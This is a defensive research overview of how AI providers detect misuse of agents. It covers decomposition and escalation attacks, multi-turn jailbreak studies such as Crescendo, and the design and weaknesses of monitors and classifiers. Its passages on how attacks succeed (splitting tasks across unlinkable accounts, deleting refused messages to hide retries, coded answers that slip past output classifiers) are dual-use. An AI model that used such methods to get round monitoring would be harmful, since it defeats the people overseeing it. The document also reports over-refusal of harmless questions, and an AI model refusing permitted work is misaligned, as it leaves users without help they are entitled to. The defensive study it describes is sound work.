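# Detecting People Who Steer AI Agents Toward Harm from Their Patterns of Use

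## Why single messages do not reveal misuse

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model's provider, the company that runs it and serves it to users, forbids some uses, such as fraud, hacking and weapons development, and looks for customers who attempt them anyway. These customers are hard to find when they split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. Providers and researchers therefore study patterns of use, such as how a conversation develops, what an account does over weeks, and whether separate accounts are used for the same purpose.

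Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a typical case in which the requests "seem individually mundane". Trading companies send similar requests every day. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used the company's Claude models to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for emails requesting price quotes, for tender documents and for lists of suppliers in several countries. Browser agents collected prices and links for roughly 40 items per tender. Some of the work was to obtain German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China for what the manager called civilian biomedical work.

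Other messages in the same account showed what the purchases were for. The manager had Claude write a director briefings in Russian that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls by routing goods through a third country. Read alongside these briefings, a request for a quote on magnetometers is recognizable as a step in sanctions evasion. Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new ones. A more careful buyer would have written the briefings without Claude, leaving investigators with only the pattern of foreign intermediaries, emails that hid the end user, and deliveries to Russia.

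Cyberattacks show why catching such customers can matter. On 24 November 2026, the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were pairing automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers can run an open model on their own machines, where no provider can monitor it, but a reseller passes requests to a provider's model, and the provider can examine those requests. The agency also said that the weaknesses under attack were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

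### What an agent does and who steers it

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a tool call, such as a command to open a web page. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and then the next step begins. A single instruction can set off many steps, so the record of a session mixes the user's words with the model's words and the tool results.

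Misuse here means that a user steers the agent toward harm. An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists "autonomous misbehavior" separately from misuse, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats misuse and misalignment as two problems. In prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in an email or a web page and the agent obeys it, which makes the account holder a victim.

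A monitor, a program that reads records of an agent's use and scores how suspicious they are, may handle one of these problems well and another badly. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and scored each by the chance that it ranks a random harmful record above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99 on injection and 0.95 on harmful tasks that a user had split up. They conclude that a monitor should watch the agent's actions regardless of where the danger comes from. This seems right for stopping an action in time, but a provider deciding whether to ban someone still has to find out whether the account holder wanted the harm.

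### What each layer of screening sees

The first safeguard is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which it applies to the current conversation. This works best when requests are openly harmful. Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian operator who built malware and fake login pages, largely by presenting the work as ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but it did less well when the operator broke up the work and continued it in later, smaller sessions, where Claude could see less of the project.

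Classifiers, a second layer, are separate programs that check what the user sends and what the model writes back. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude, each detecting a specific type of violation while the main conversation goes on. When a classifier detects a violation, the provider can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so each check must use little compute. They also fail sometimes. In January 2026 the company acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

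The third layer is account enforcement, where the provider looks at a customer's violations over time and may warn the customer or close the account. If the provider counted only classifier flags, an account that never triggered a classifier would appear to have no violations. Anthropic therefore also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate. When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer's screen and keyboard, it used these summaries to select users for review and took action where reviewers confirmed a violation.

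### Escalation and decomposition

Two ways of getting around these layers recur in the research. One is escalation, in which a user moves a conversation by small steps from harmless requests to a harmful one. It is a form of jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. Escalation works on many models, but it leaves evidence, because at some point the conversation contains an answer that the model should not have given.

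In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into subtasks that each look harmless, collects the answers and assembles them elsewhere. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that no individual answer need be prohibited, since the harm appears only in the combination. Pramod and colleagues formalize this as a harmful goal *h* and a series of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, although no single request does. In the data they use, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. A message classifier could therefore judge every request correctly and still let the whole task through.

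In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote fifty harmful biology questions that weak models get wrong and that safety-trained models usually refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly. When the questions were split into subtasks, it answered 48% of the subtasks, and a weak model that combined those answers got roughly half the original questions right. The questions were multiple choice, so luck accounts for part of that score. In the internal representations of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, jailbreak prompts lay close to the questions that models refuse, while the subtasks mostly lay among harmless biology questions.

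Brown and colleagues infer that detecting misuse from individual prompts is impossible. This looks correct for well-made subtasks, but it is too strong as a general claim because many people ask for harmful things outright, as the Iranian operator did in the requests that were refused.

### Four units of observation

A provider can judge use of its agent by message, conversation, account or group of accounts. The unit it chooses determines which kinds of misuse it can detect.

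A single message is the easiest unit to monitor because a classifier can check it before the model answers, and the provider can then delete it. But much sensitive knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The same fact about a virus may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, so a stricter filter mostly hurts ordinary users. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" was enough to make Claude Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model, an error that Anthropic soon fixed. Such a filter also mainly catches clumsy misusers. Anthropic's threat investigators regard open malicious intent as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated.

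A monitor that reads the whole conversation can notice where the requests are heading, or that the fifth makes sense only as a follow-up to the second. This takes more computation. If the monitor rereads everything after each new message, a conversation of *n* messages requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 message readings, which for 70 messages is 2,485 instead of 70. Storing intermediate results or summaries reduces the computation. Rereading does not help, though, when a user opens a new conversation for each subtask.

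Reviewing an account's conversations together can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and had divided the work so that no session showed its full purpose. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours was asking Claude why the test had failed. *Magnet* (2026) identifies the lack of memory between sessions as the main failure of current misuse detection. It proposes tracking what a user has got the system to produce over time, separately from any guess about intent.

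Finding patterns across messages requires storing them, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic says that analysing each interaction separately and discarding the data at once is not enough, and it began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept. An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Someone may be using stolen credentials, or the account may belong to a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so its history mixed the projects of people who had no connection to each other.

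**The group of accounts** is the widest unit. When the organisers of a campaign (all the activity that serves one harmful goal) use several accounts, it is the only unit that can cover the whole campaign. The Iranian operator worked through free accounts in 16 separate organisations. Brown and colleagues cite a scheme in which people with false identities used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs. Asking for help with a cover letter is ordinary, so the provider had to compare many users' histories to see the fraud.

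Judging linked accounts as a group introduces a new kind of error. A provider must keep and compare data from a great many customers, then decide which accounts belong together, and a wrong link puts an innocent customer under suspicion. Correct links can look odd too. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. People who expect this scrutiny will also try to keep their accounts from being linked. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* points out that monitors with memory have done well in studies where they could see all the requests whose answers the attacker combined, which a well-hidden group would prevent.

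### How to count a monitor's successes and errors

Four measures describe how well a monitor performs, and all of them come from one table of counts. In the invented example below, a monitor reads 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
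- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 80 of 278, or about 29%.
- **The base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful before any monitoring: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

Recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so a change in the mix does not by itself alter either. Precision depends on both kinds of case and falls as misuse gets rarer. Test sets seldom have a realistic mix. The main decomposition set of Pramod and colleagues contains 582 harmful records and 583 harmless ones, so they report recall with the false positive rate limited to 10%, a measure that does not depend on the mix. In the table, that limit would allow up to 990 false alarms for at most 100 real cases, more than most review teams would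 want.

These rates also depend on the unit being counted. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) counts a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, and counts false positives per harmless conversation. Under this rule, a long campaign gives the monitor many chances to catch it. If the monitor has a 5% chance of stopping each harmful request, independently of the others, the chance that it stops at least one of 40 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, although most of the requests still get through.

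With a false positive rate of 2% per conversation, an ordinary customer who has 50 harmless conversations has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors probably cluster by occupation, so a virologist may be flagged every week while most people go a year without a flag.

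## What research on multi-turn jailbreaks measures

Most of what researchers know about escalation comes from studies of multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker uses several messages to get an answer the model would refuse to give if asked directly. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. These studies measure how often attacks succeed, not how often customers try them. They help providers mainly because the reason an attack works determines the traces it leaves.

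### How the experiments work

The researcher starts from a list of goals that a model should refuse, usually from a public collection such as AdvBench or HarmBench. An attacker, either a person or another language model, converses with a target model and tries to achieve each goal. A judge, usually a third language model, decides whether the target's reply counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual definition of the attack success rate. With *n* goals and at most *K* replies per goal:

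success rate = (number of goals with at least one successful reply) / *n*

The rate counts goals, so one harmful reply after 99 refusals is a full success. It can never fall as *K* grows.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that the reply contained no stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a language model scored how specific and convincing the reply was. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

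Language models also make mistakes as judges. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges with human labels. On replies from a small DeepSeek model, one judge marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful, and the other agreed with the human labels 13% of the time. On replies from some other models, the same judges agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time.

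### The 2024 studies

Microsoft researchers introduced the best-known method, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). The attacker escalates by building each message on the model's own answers. The researchers first did this by hand and got the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models of the time to do nearly all of ten tasks.

The researchers then automated the method, using GPT-4 as both attacker and judge, and ran it ten times on each of 50 AdvBench tasks, with up to ten rounds per run. Whenever the target refused, the program withdrew the message and tried another wording. A second judge checked the first one's reasoning, and the researchers reviewed the highest-scoring replies. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and 98% of tasks succeeded at least once. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. The best single-message attack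 in the comparison scored 37.0% and 86% on GPT-4.

Later that year, the data company Scale AI tested human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced testers pursued 240 HarmBench goals against four models with special defences against jailbreaks. Up to three testers worked independently on each goal, for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the successes.

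On three of the defences, the humans' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined result of six automated single-message attacks. On the fourth, a closed model, their success rate was 70.4%, although its developers had reported 0% for earlier automated attacks. About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn. Successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

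The Scale AI study showed that a model could score low on automated single-message tests and still be unsafe against a patient person. It did not show that the number of turns made the difference, because the humans were also more ingenious than the programs and could try as often as the time allowed. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated results.

A smaller study from the same year, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024), varied only the number of turns. It disguised harmful requests with simple word codes and sent the same content either in one message or in several. The success rates were close, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but the attacks that succeeded often differed. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only as a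 single message. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked in several messages also worked in one.

### Newer models and equal conditions

By 2026 there were dozens of multi-turn jailbreak methods, most of them tested under their inventors' own rules. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 159 HarmBench goals. It first ran each method with its own judge and original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges per goal. It then limited every method to ten exchanges with no restarts, and counted a success only when three judges agreed.

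| Method | GPT-4o, original rules | GPT-4o, equal rules | GPT-5, original rules | GPT-5, equal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

Under the same rules for every method, the best one succeeded on 67.3% of the goals with GPT-4o and 25.2% with GPT-5. Newer models can evidently be much harder to jailbreak through escalation, though GPT-5 is more than a year old and classifiers around the model may explain part of its lower score. A success rate also depends on which attacks exist when someone measures it. When Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming, the resulting attack beat both on 19 of 21 models.

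Attacks have also become easier to automate. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), four reasoning models each held ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant target. Its responses received the maximum harm score on only 2.86% of the test items. One of the attackers, Qwen3 235B, mostly failed because it kept explaining its strategy to its target.

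The very high success rates in some recent benchmarks need careful reading. Song and colleagues report that, according to one judge, their scripted conversations succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 74.8% of the time on the first try and 88.4% within ten tries. But they kept only scripts that already worked on other models, so their figures measure how well proven attacks transfer to another model. An attacker starting from nothing would probably do worse.

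*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often models refused harmful tasks in a single-turn test and in a multi-turn test where they worked as agents with tools. Across eight models, the refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn test, and the other four refused more often in the single-turn test. The comparison is rough because different people built the two tests, but it gives no reason to think that long sessions by themselves make agents more compliant.

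### Build-up or repeated attempts

Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks work better over several turns. Some think the model complies because each small request looks reasonable given what it has already written. The 2025 paper *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* instead attributes the effect to repeated attempts. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time.

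If each of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. A 10% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over ten attempts. A study that allows ten replies to a multi-turn attacker and one to a single-message attacker could therefore report success rates of 65% and 10% even if building up over several turns made no difference. A study needs to give both attackers the same number of attempts to isolate the effect of the build-up.

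Many comparisons don't show that a multi-turn attack beats an equal number of single-turn attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns against 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Similarly, a single Crescendo run against GPT-4, with up to ten rounds, succeeded 56.2% of the time, while ten separate messages from the leading single-message attack achieved 86% of the tasks. That comparison is imperfect, however, because the separate messages were very long and Crescendo's early rounds did not yet ask for the goal.

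The formula usually overstates how much retrying helps, because some goals are much harder than others. If a model always complies with half of the goals and never with the rest, ten attempts at each goal achieve no more than one attempt. In Song and colleagues' data, the small DeepSeek model complied with 26.6% of the scripts on the first try, according to the GPT-based judge. The formula predicts 95% within ten tries, but the measured figure was 77.9%.

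That is still a large gain, and it requires no skill. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old, small model, 100 times each without changing a word. None had succeeded in a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries, by the stricter judge's count. Some of the replies were incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attacks under a tighter limit of ten exchanges. On GPT-5, the success rate of Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and that of X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8%, as scored by each method's own judge. Crescendo's success rate stayed at about 24%. Retries seem to explain much of the success of some methods but little of Crescendo's, although even the tighter limit allowed three retries per turn.

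*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review with its own experiments, supports the build-up side. It compared three ways of pursuing the same goals. GPT-4o complied with 12% of direct requests, 18% of requests repeated with small changes, and 71% of requests reached by gradual escalation. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%. This is good evidence that a long conversation is not enough by itself. It does not settle the dispute, because the repeated requests stayed in one conversation, where earlier refusals remained in the model's context. Someone who opens a new conversation for each try may do better.

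Russinovich and colleagues tested the build-up more directly by removing earlier messages from a short conversation with Llama 2 70B. The conversation had a mild goal, which was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance that the model would comply with the final request from the first word of its response. That chance was 99.9% after the full lead-in and 17.3% without the opening message. It fell below 1% when the user named the word instead of referring back to the model's previous answer. This is one example on one old model, but retries cannot explain these differences.

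In another Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took five successful Crescendo conversations and trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing harmful or harmless text. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The more of the conversation they included, the less the model's internal activity resembled its activity on harmful text. Pasting the whole history into one message gave nearly the same result. So the effect seems to come from the accumulated text and hardly at all from its division into turns, which fits the small average difference that Gibbs and colleagues found.

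Some multi-turn attacks probably work because the conversation builds up gradually, and others because the attacker gets more tries, so a provider should expect both kinds. Build-up has an effect in Crescendo-style conversations, but many papers overstate it because they compare single-turn and multi-turn success rates without giving attackers equal numbers of tries.

### The observable signs of escalation

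An attacker who relies on retries gets many refusals. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the attacker is refused nine times on average before the first success, and if the chance is 1%, 99 times. A monitor could look for a cluster of refusals to nearly identical requests, followed by an answer. If the attacker starts a new conversation for each attempt, the provider has to look across the account's history to find the cluster.

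Refusals can disappear even within one conversation. The automated version of Crescendo removes each refused message before it tries again, much as a user can edit a message in a chat window, so the remaining conversation looks cooperative. A monitor that reads only this final version misses the retries. Detecting them requires a log of every request, including those the user withdrew.

An attack that builds up gradually may trigger no refusals, but its topic drifts from a general subject toward a specific harmful product. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found that the most effective pace of escalation varied between models, so a monitor should not rely on the drift being steady. They conclude that someone generally has to read the whole conversation to see the intent behind such attacks.

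Another sign of build-up is that the user relies on the model's earlier answers. These messages can be short and innocent because the harmful detail is in the replies they refer to, so a monitor that reads only the user's messages would detect little. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results also suggest scoring the newest answer separately from the history, since their classifiers usually marked more of the final answer as harmful when the model was given only the last exchange. They studied the target model's own activity, so their results don't show whether a long, friendly lead-in also misleads a separate monitor.

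Rewording fits both explanations. Someone who relies on retries rewords the request to get a different reply, and someone using Crescendo rewords any step that the model refuses. Rewording shows that the user is persistent, but it is weak evidence of how an attack works or whether there is one.

All four signs occur in ordinary use. People learning about a subject move from general questions to specific ones, and people editing a draft with a model keep referring to the previous version. A reply that goes wrong late in a conversation isn't proof of an attack either. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) draws on real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one failed to meet the benchmark's requirements.

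Refusals and retries are common among harmless users because models refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) covers 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each and reports that refusals became more frequent as the conversations went on. A sensible user then explains what the request is for. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), such explanations restored much of the usefulness of conversations that began with a flat refusal. The first refusal was also a poor guide to how safe the whole conversation would be, so a monitor should not close a case because the model refused at first. Some users get angry instead, and *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users escalate or leave when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word.

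Comparing a user's successive attempts probably helps distinguish attackers from legitimate users. A user with a legitimate purpose often adds information or settles for something safer, while an attacker pursues the same goal in different words. But an attacker can also invent a legitimate purpose. A stronger sign is that the model eventually provides what it refused earlier, though this also happens when a user gets the model to correct a mistaken refusal.

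Attack benchmarks do not measure how often harmless users show these signs, so they cannot give a sign's precision. If, say, 60% of escalation attempts and 3% of ordinary conversations contained a reworded request after a refusal, and one conversation in 1,000 were an escalation attempt, only about 2% of the conversations with this sign would be attacks. A provider would have to get the actual rates from its own logs.

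## Scoring a conversation as it develops

To stop escalation or decomposition in time, a monitor has to judge the conversation while it is still going on. A sequential monitor does this by scoring the whole conversation again after every request. It is usually a language model with written instructions, separate from the model that does the work, and it repeats the same steps each time:

1. The user sends a request, and the monitor reads it together with everything that came before.
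2. The monitor infers what the requests add up to, for example that questions about a company's staff, its email format and its login page could all serve a phishing attack.
3. It expresses this judgement as a score, such as a probability of harmful intent or a number from 1 to 10.
4. The software around the monitor compares the score with a threshold. If the score is lower, the agent takes the next step. Otherwise, the software stops the conversation or sends it to a reviewer.

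Scoring each message by itself and keeping a running total would take less computation, but it fails when every subtask looks harmless, because a sum of near-zero scores stays near zero. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) built such a monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions*. It caught only 12% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the other conversations, though half of its scores came from simple keyword matching.

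### The DecomposedHarm study

The 2025 paper *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 harmful tasks across agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version split into subtasks that look benign. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

The researchers then added a sequential monitor, which ran on a small, cheap model with carefully written instructions and reached a "defense success rate" of 93%. Pramod and colleagues explain that each harmful sequence has a label on the subtask that makes the goal achievable, and a monitor gets credit if it flags the sequence at or before that subtask. If the monitor's misses are spread evenly over the tasks, about 6% of attacks on GPT-4o would still succeed (7% of 87%).

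The monitor did better than Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It cut costs by 90% and delay by 50% compared with other monitors, but a provider that has no monitor would still pay more by adding it. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, o3-mini in January 2025 and Llama Guard 4 in April 2025.

In a harder test, the researchers mixed many random tasks into the harmful sequences and used automated attacks to look for weaknesses in the monitor. They report that the monitor remained robust and call the defence "surprisingly easy".

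*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an earlier study of tasks split in this way, had much less encouraging results. It used 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. Splitting the tasks cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from about 50% to 10%, and the agent still completed most of the work. Language models used as monitors told malicious from benign intentions with at most 86% accuracy, and adding unrelated subtasks made them far less accurate. More capable models were not reliably better monitors, and neither basic changes to the instructions nor combining several monitors reliably helped.

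The two studies disagree most about unrelated tasks. Pramod and colleagues interpret the DecomposedHarm results as showing that random subtasks make recognition harder. Mixing them in therefore probably hurts every monitor, though a well-instructed one may start out accurate enough to still perform well. The studies also used different tasks, and 50 tasks is a small sample.

The retest by Pramod and colleagues supports the high detection rate. They took the agent tasks from DecomposedHarm, had a newer model, Gemma 4, play the agent, and limited false positives to 10% of harmless records. A sequential monitor that also ran on Gemma 4 caught 96% of the harmful records, and two of the original study's prompts caught 94% and 95%. But a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78%. Many of these tasks must therefore contain a step that looks harmful by itself once the agent carries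 it out, which makes the dataset easier than one whose subtasks each look harmless.

### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor can catch nearly every harmful conversation and still flag most of them at the wrong time. In one of the records that Pramod and colleagues discuss, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data out at message 68. By message 71, a flag is too late to prevent the attack. Flagging the conversation at message 1 would stop it, but on almost no evidence, and would probably also stop harmless users who begin the same way.

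Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that achieves the goal. They count a monitor as timely only if its first flag falls inside this window. By this measure, the sequential monitor's 96% drops to 17%. A version that rated only the agent's actions reached 43%, and the best monitor reached 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps.

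The 17% understates how well the sequential monitor timed its warnings. The monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, and a provider would hardly mind a warning one message early. After adjusting for this, the researchers found its timing comparable to that of the version that rated actions. The start of each window is also uncertain, because language models placed it, and when two of them labelled the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

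The researchers also copied the harmful records and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, and the sequential monitor usually scored the refusal message at least 8 out of 10. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. That is right if the purpose is to interrupt an action, but a provider that wants to find people who attempt misuse would want to keep many of the flags.

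### Reading the answer before the user does

The original sequential monitor scored only the user's requests, so it could not measure how much detail the model's answers had revealed. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor that checks each answer and passes or blocks it before the user receives it.

TurnGate is meant to block the earliest answer that completes a harmful capability. Let *x*ₜ be the conversation up to turn *t*, including the answer that is about to go out, and let *g* be the harmful goal. Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) equals 1 if a capable person could achieve *g* with the information in *x*ₜ, and 0 otherwise. The closing turn is then

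*c* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1

If no turn meets the condition, *c* is infinite and the monitor should never block. Blocking before *c* refuses someone who does not yet have enough to do harm, and blocking after *c* is too late.

To get examples with known closing turns, the researchers ran an automated attacker against commercial models. It tried different lines of questioning, and after each answer an evaluator checked whether the attacker had learned enough. This produced 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers added 8,000 harmless ones with the same technical vocabulary. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first on the correct decision at each turn and then by reinforcement learning, with penalties for blocking early or late and for blocking harmless users.

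The table shows results on dialogues that the researchers kept out of training. The first column of figures covers harmless dialogues and the other three cover harmful ones.

| Monitor | Harmless: passed | Harmful: blocked at the closing turn | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, requests only (sequential monitor) | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
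| GPT-5.2, requests and answers | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

The sequential monitor does far worse here than on DecomposedHarm, even though it runs on a much newer model. This test is harder and probably more realistic, because the harmless dialogues were designed to resemble the harmful ones and the attacker adapted its questions to the answers it got. The test also comes from developers of a rival method, who had less reason to perfect the sequential monitor's instructions.

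Training on labelled closing turns seems to explain more of TurnGate's lead than access to the answers does. GPT-5.2 could read the answers too, but at nearly the same pass rate for harmless dialogues, it missed 79% of the harmful ones, while TurnGate missed 18%. However, the benefit of training did not fully transfer to a new subject. TurnGate missed 21% of harmful cybersecurity dialogues when it had trained on cybersecurity and 50% when it had trained only on chemistry.

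An attacker that keeps trying is also more likely to get past TurnGate. Shen and colleagues let the automated attacker change its approach whenever TurnGate blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 26% of its goals in the first round of five attempts, and on nearly 68% within five rounds.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* also notes that a provider using this kind of monitor must either delay the start of the answer until the check is complete, or show the answer as the model writes it and risk blocking text only after the user has seen it.

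Anthropic's classifiers check the answer as the model writes it. An earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another that saw only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded language that meant nothing without the question. The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the conversation.

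Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate per query was about half as high with the exchange classifier, but that estimate rests on only two attacks.

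Anthropic's exchange classifier checks whether an exchange contains harmful content, so it is better suited to detecting escalation than decomposition. TurnGate evaluates what the answers amount to together.

### The cost of rereading

Suppose a conversation has 50 turns of 200 tokens each. A monitor that reads every turn once processes 50 × 200 = 10,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every turn processes 200 tokens at the first turn, 400 at the second and 10,000 at the last. The total is

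200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 200 × 1,275 = 255,000 tokens

That is 25.5 times as much, and the ratio grows as the conversation gets longer. The problem is worse with agents because tool results, such as web pages and program output, are often thousands of tokens long.

The simplest way to use fewer tokens is to check less often. If the monitor rereads the transcript only every fifth turn, the total falls to 55,000 tokens, but up to four turns can pass before it detects anything, which may be too many for an agent that can send money or delete files.

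Caching avoids much of the cost without delaying the check. As a language model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token, and these stay valid as long as nothing earlier in the text changes. The provider can store them and compute only the new turn. In the example, the monitor would process 10,000 new tokens and reuse stored results for the other 245,000. If a reused token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the total cost equals that of 34,500 new tokens. Cunningham and colleagues say caching makes their exchange classifier affordable to run while the model is writing.

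Caching loses no information, since the monitor still works from the full transcript. It takes up memory, and the provider has to decide how long to keep the stored results for a user who may come back tomorrow. If the user edits an early message, the monitor has to reprocess everything after it.

Cunningham and colleagues saved the most computation by not running a compute-heavy monitor on most traffic. Their final system starts with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the internal activity of the model answering the user. That model has already processed the conversation, so the probe doesn't need to process it again. For a mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes 8 billion.

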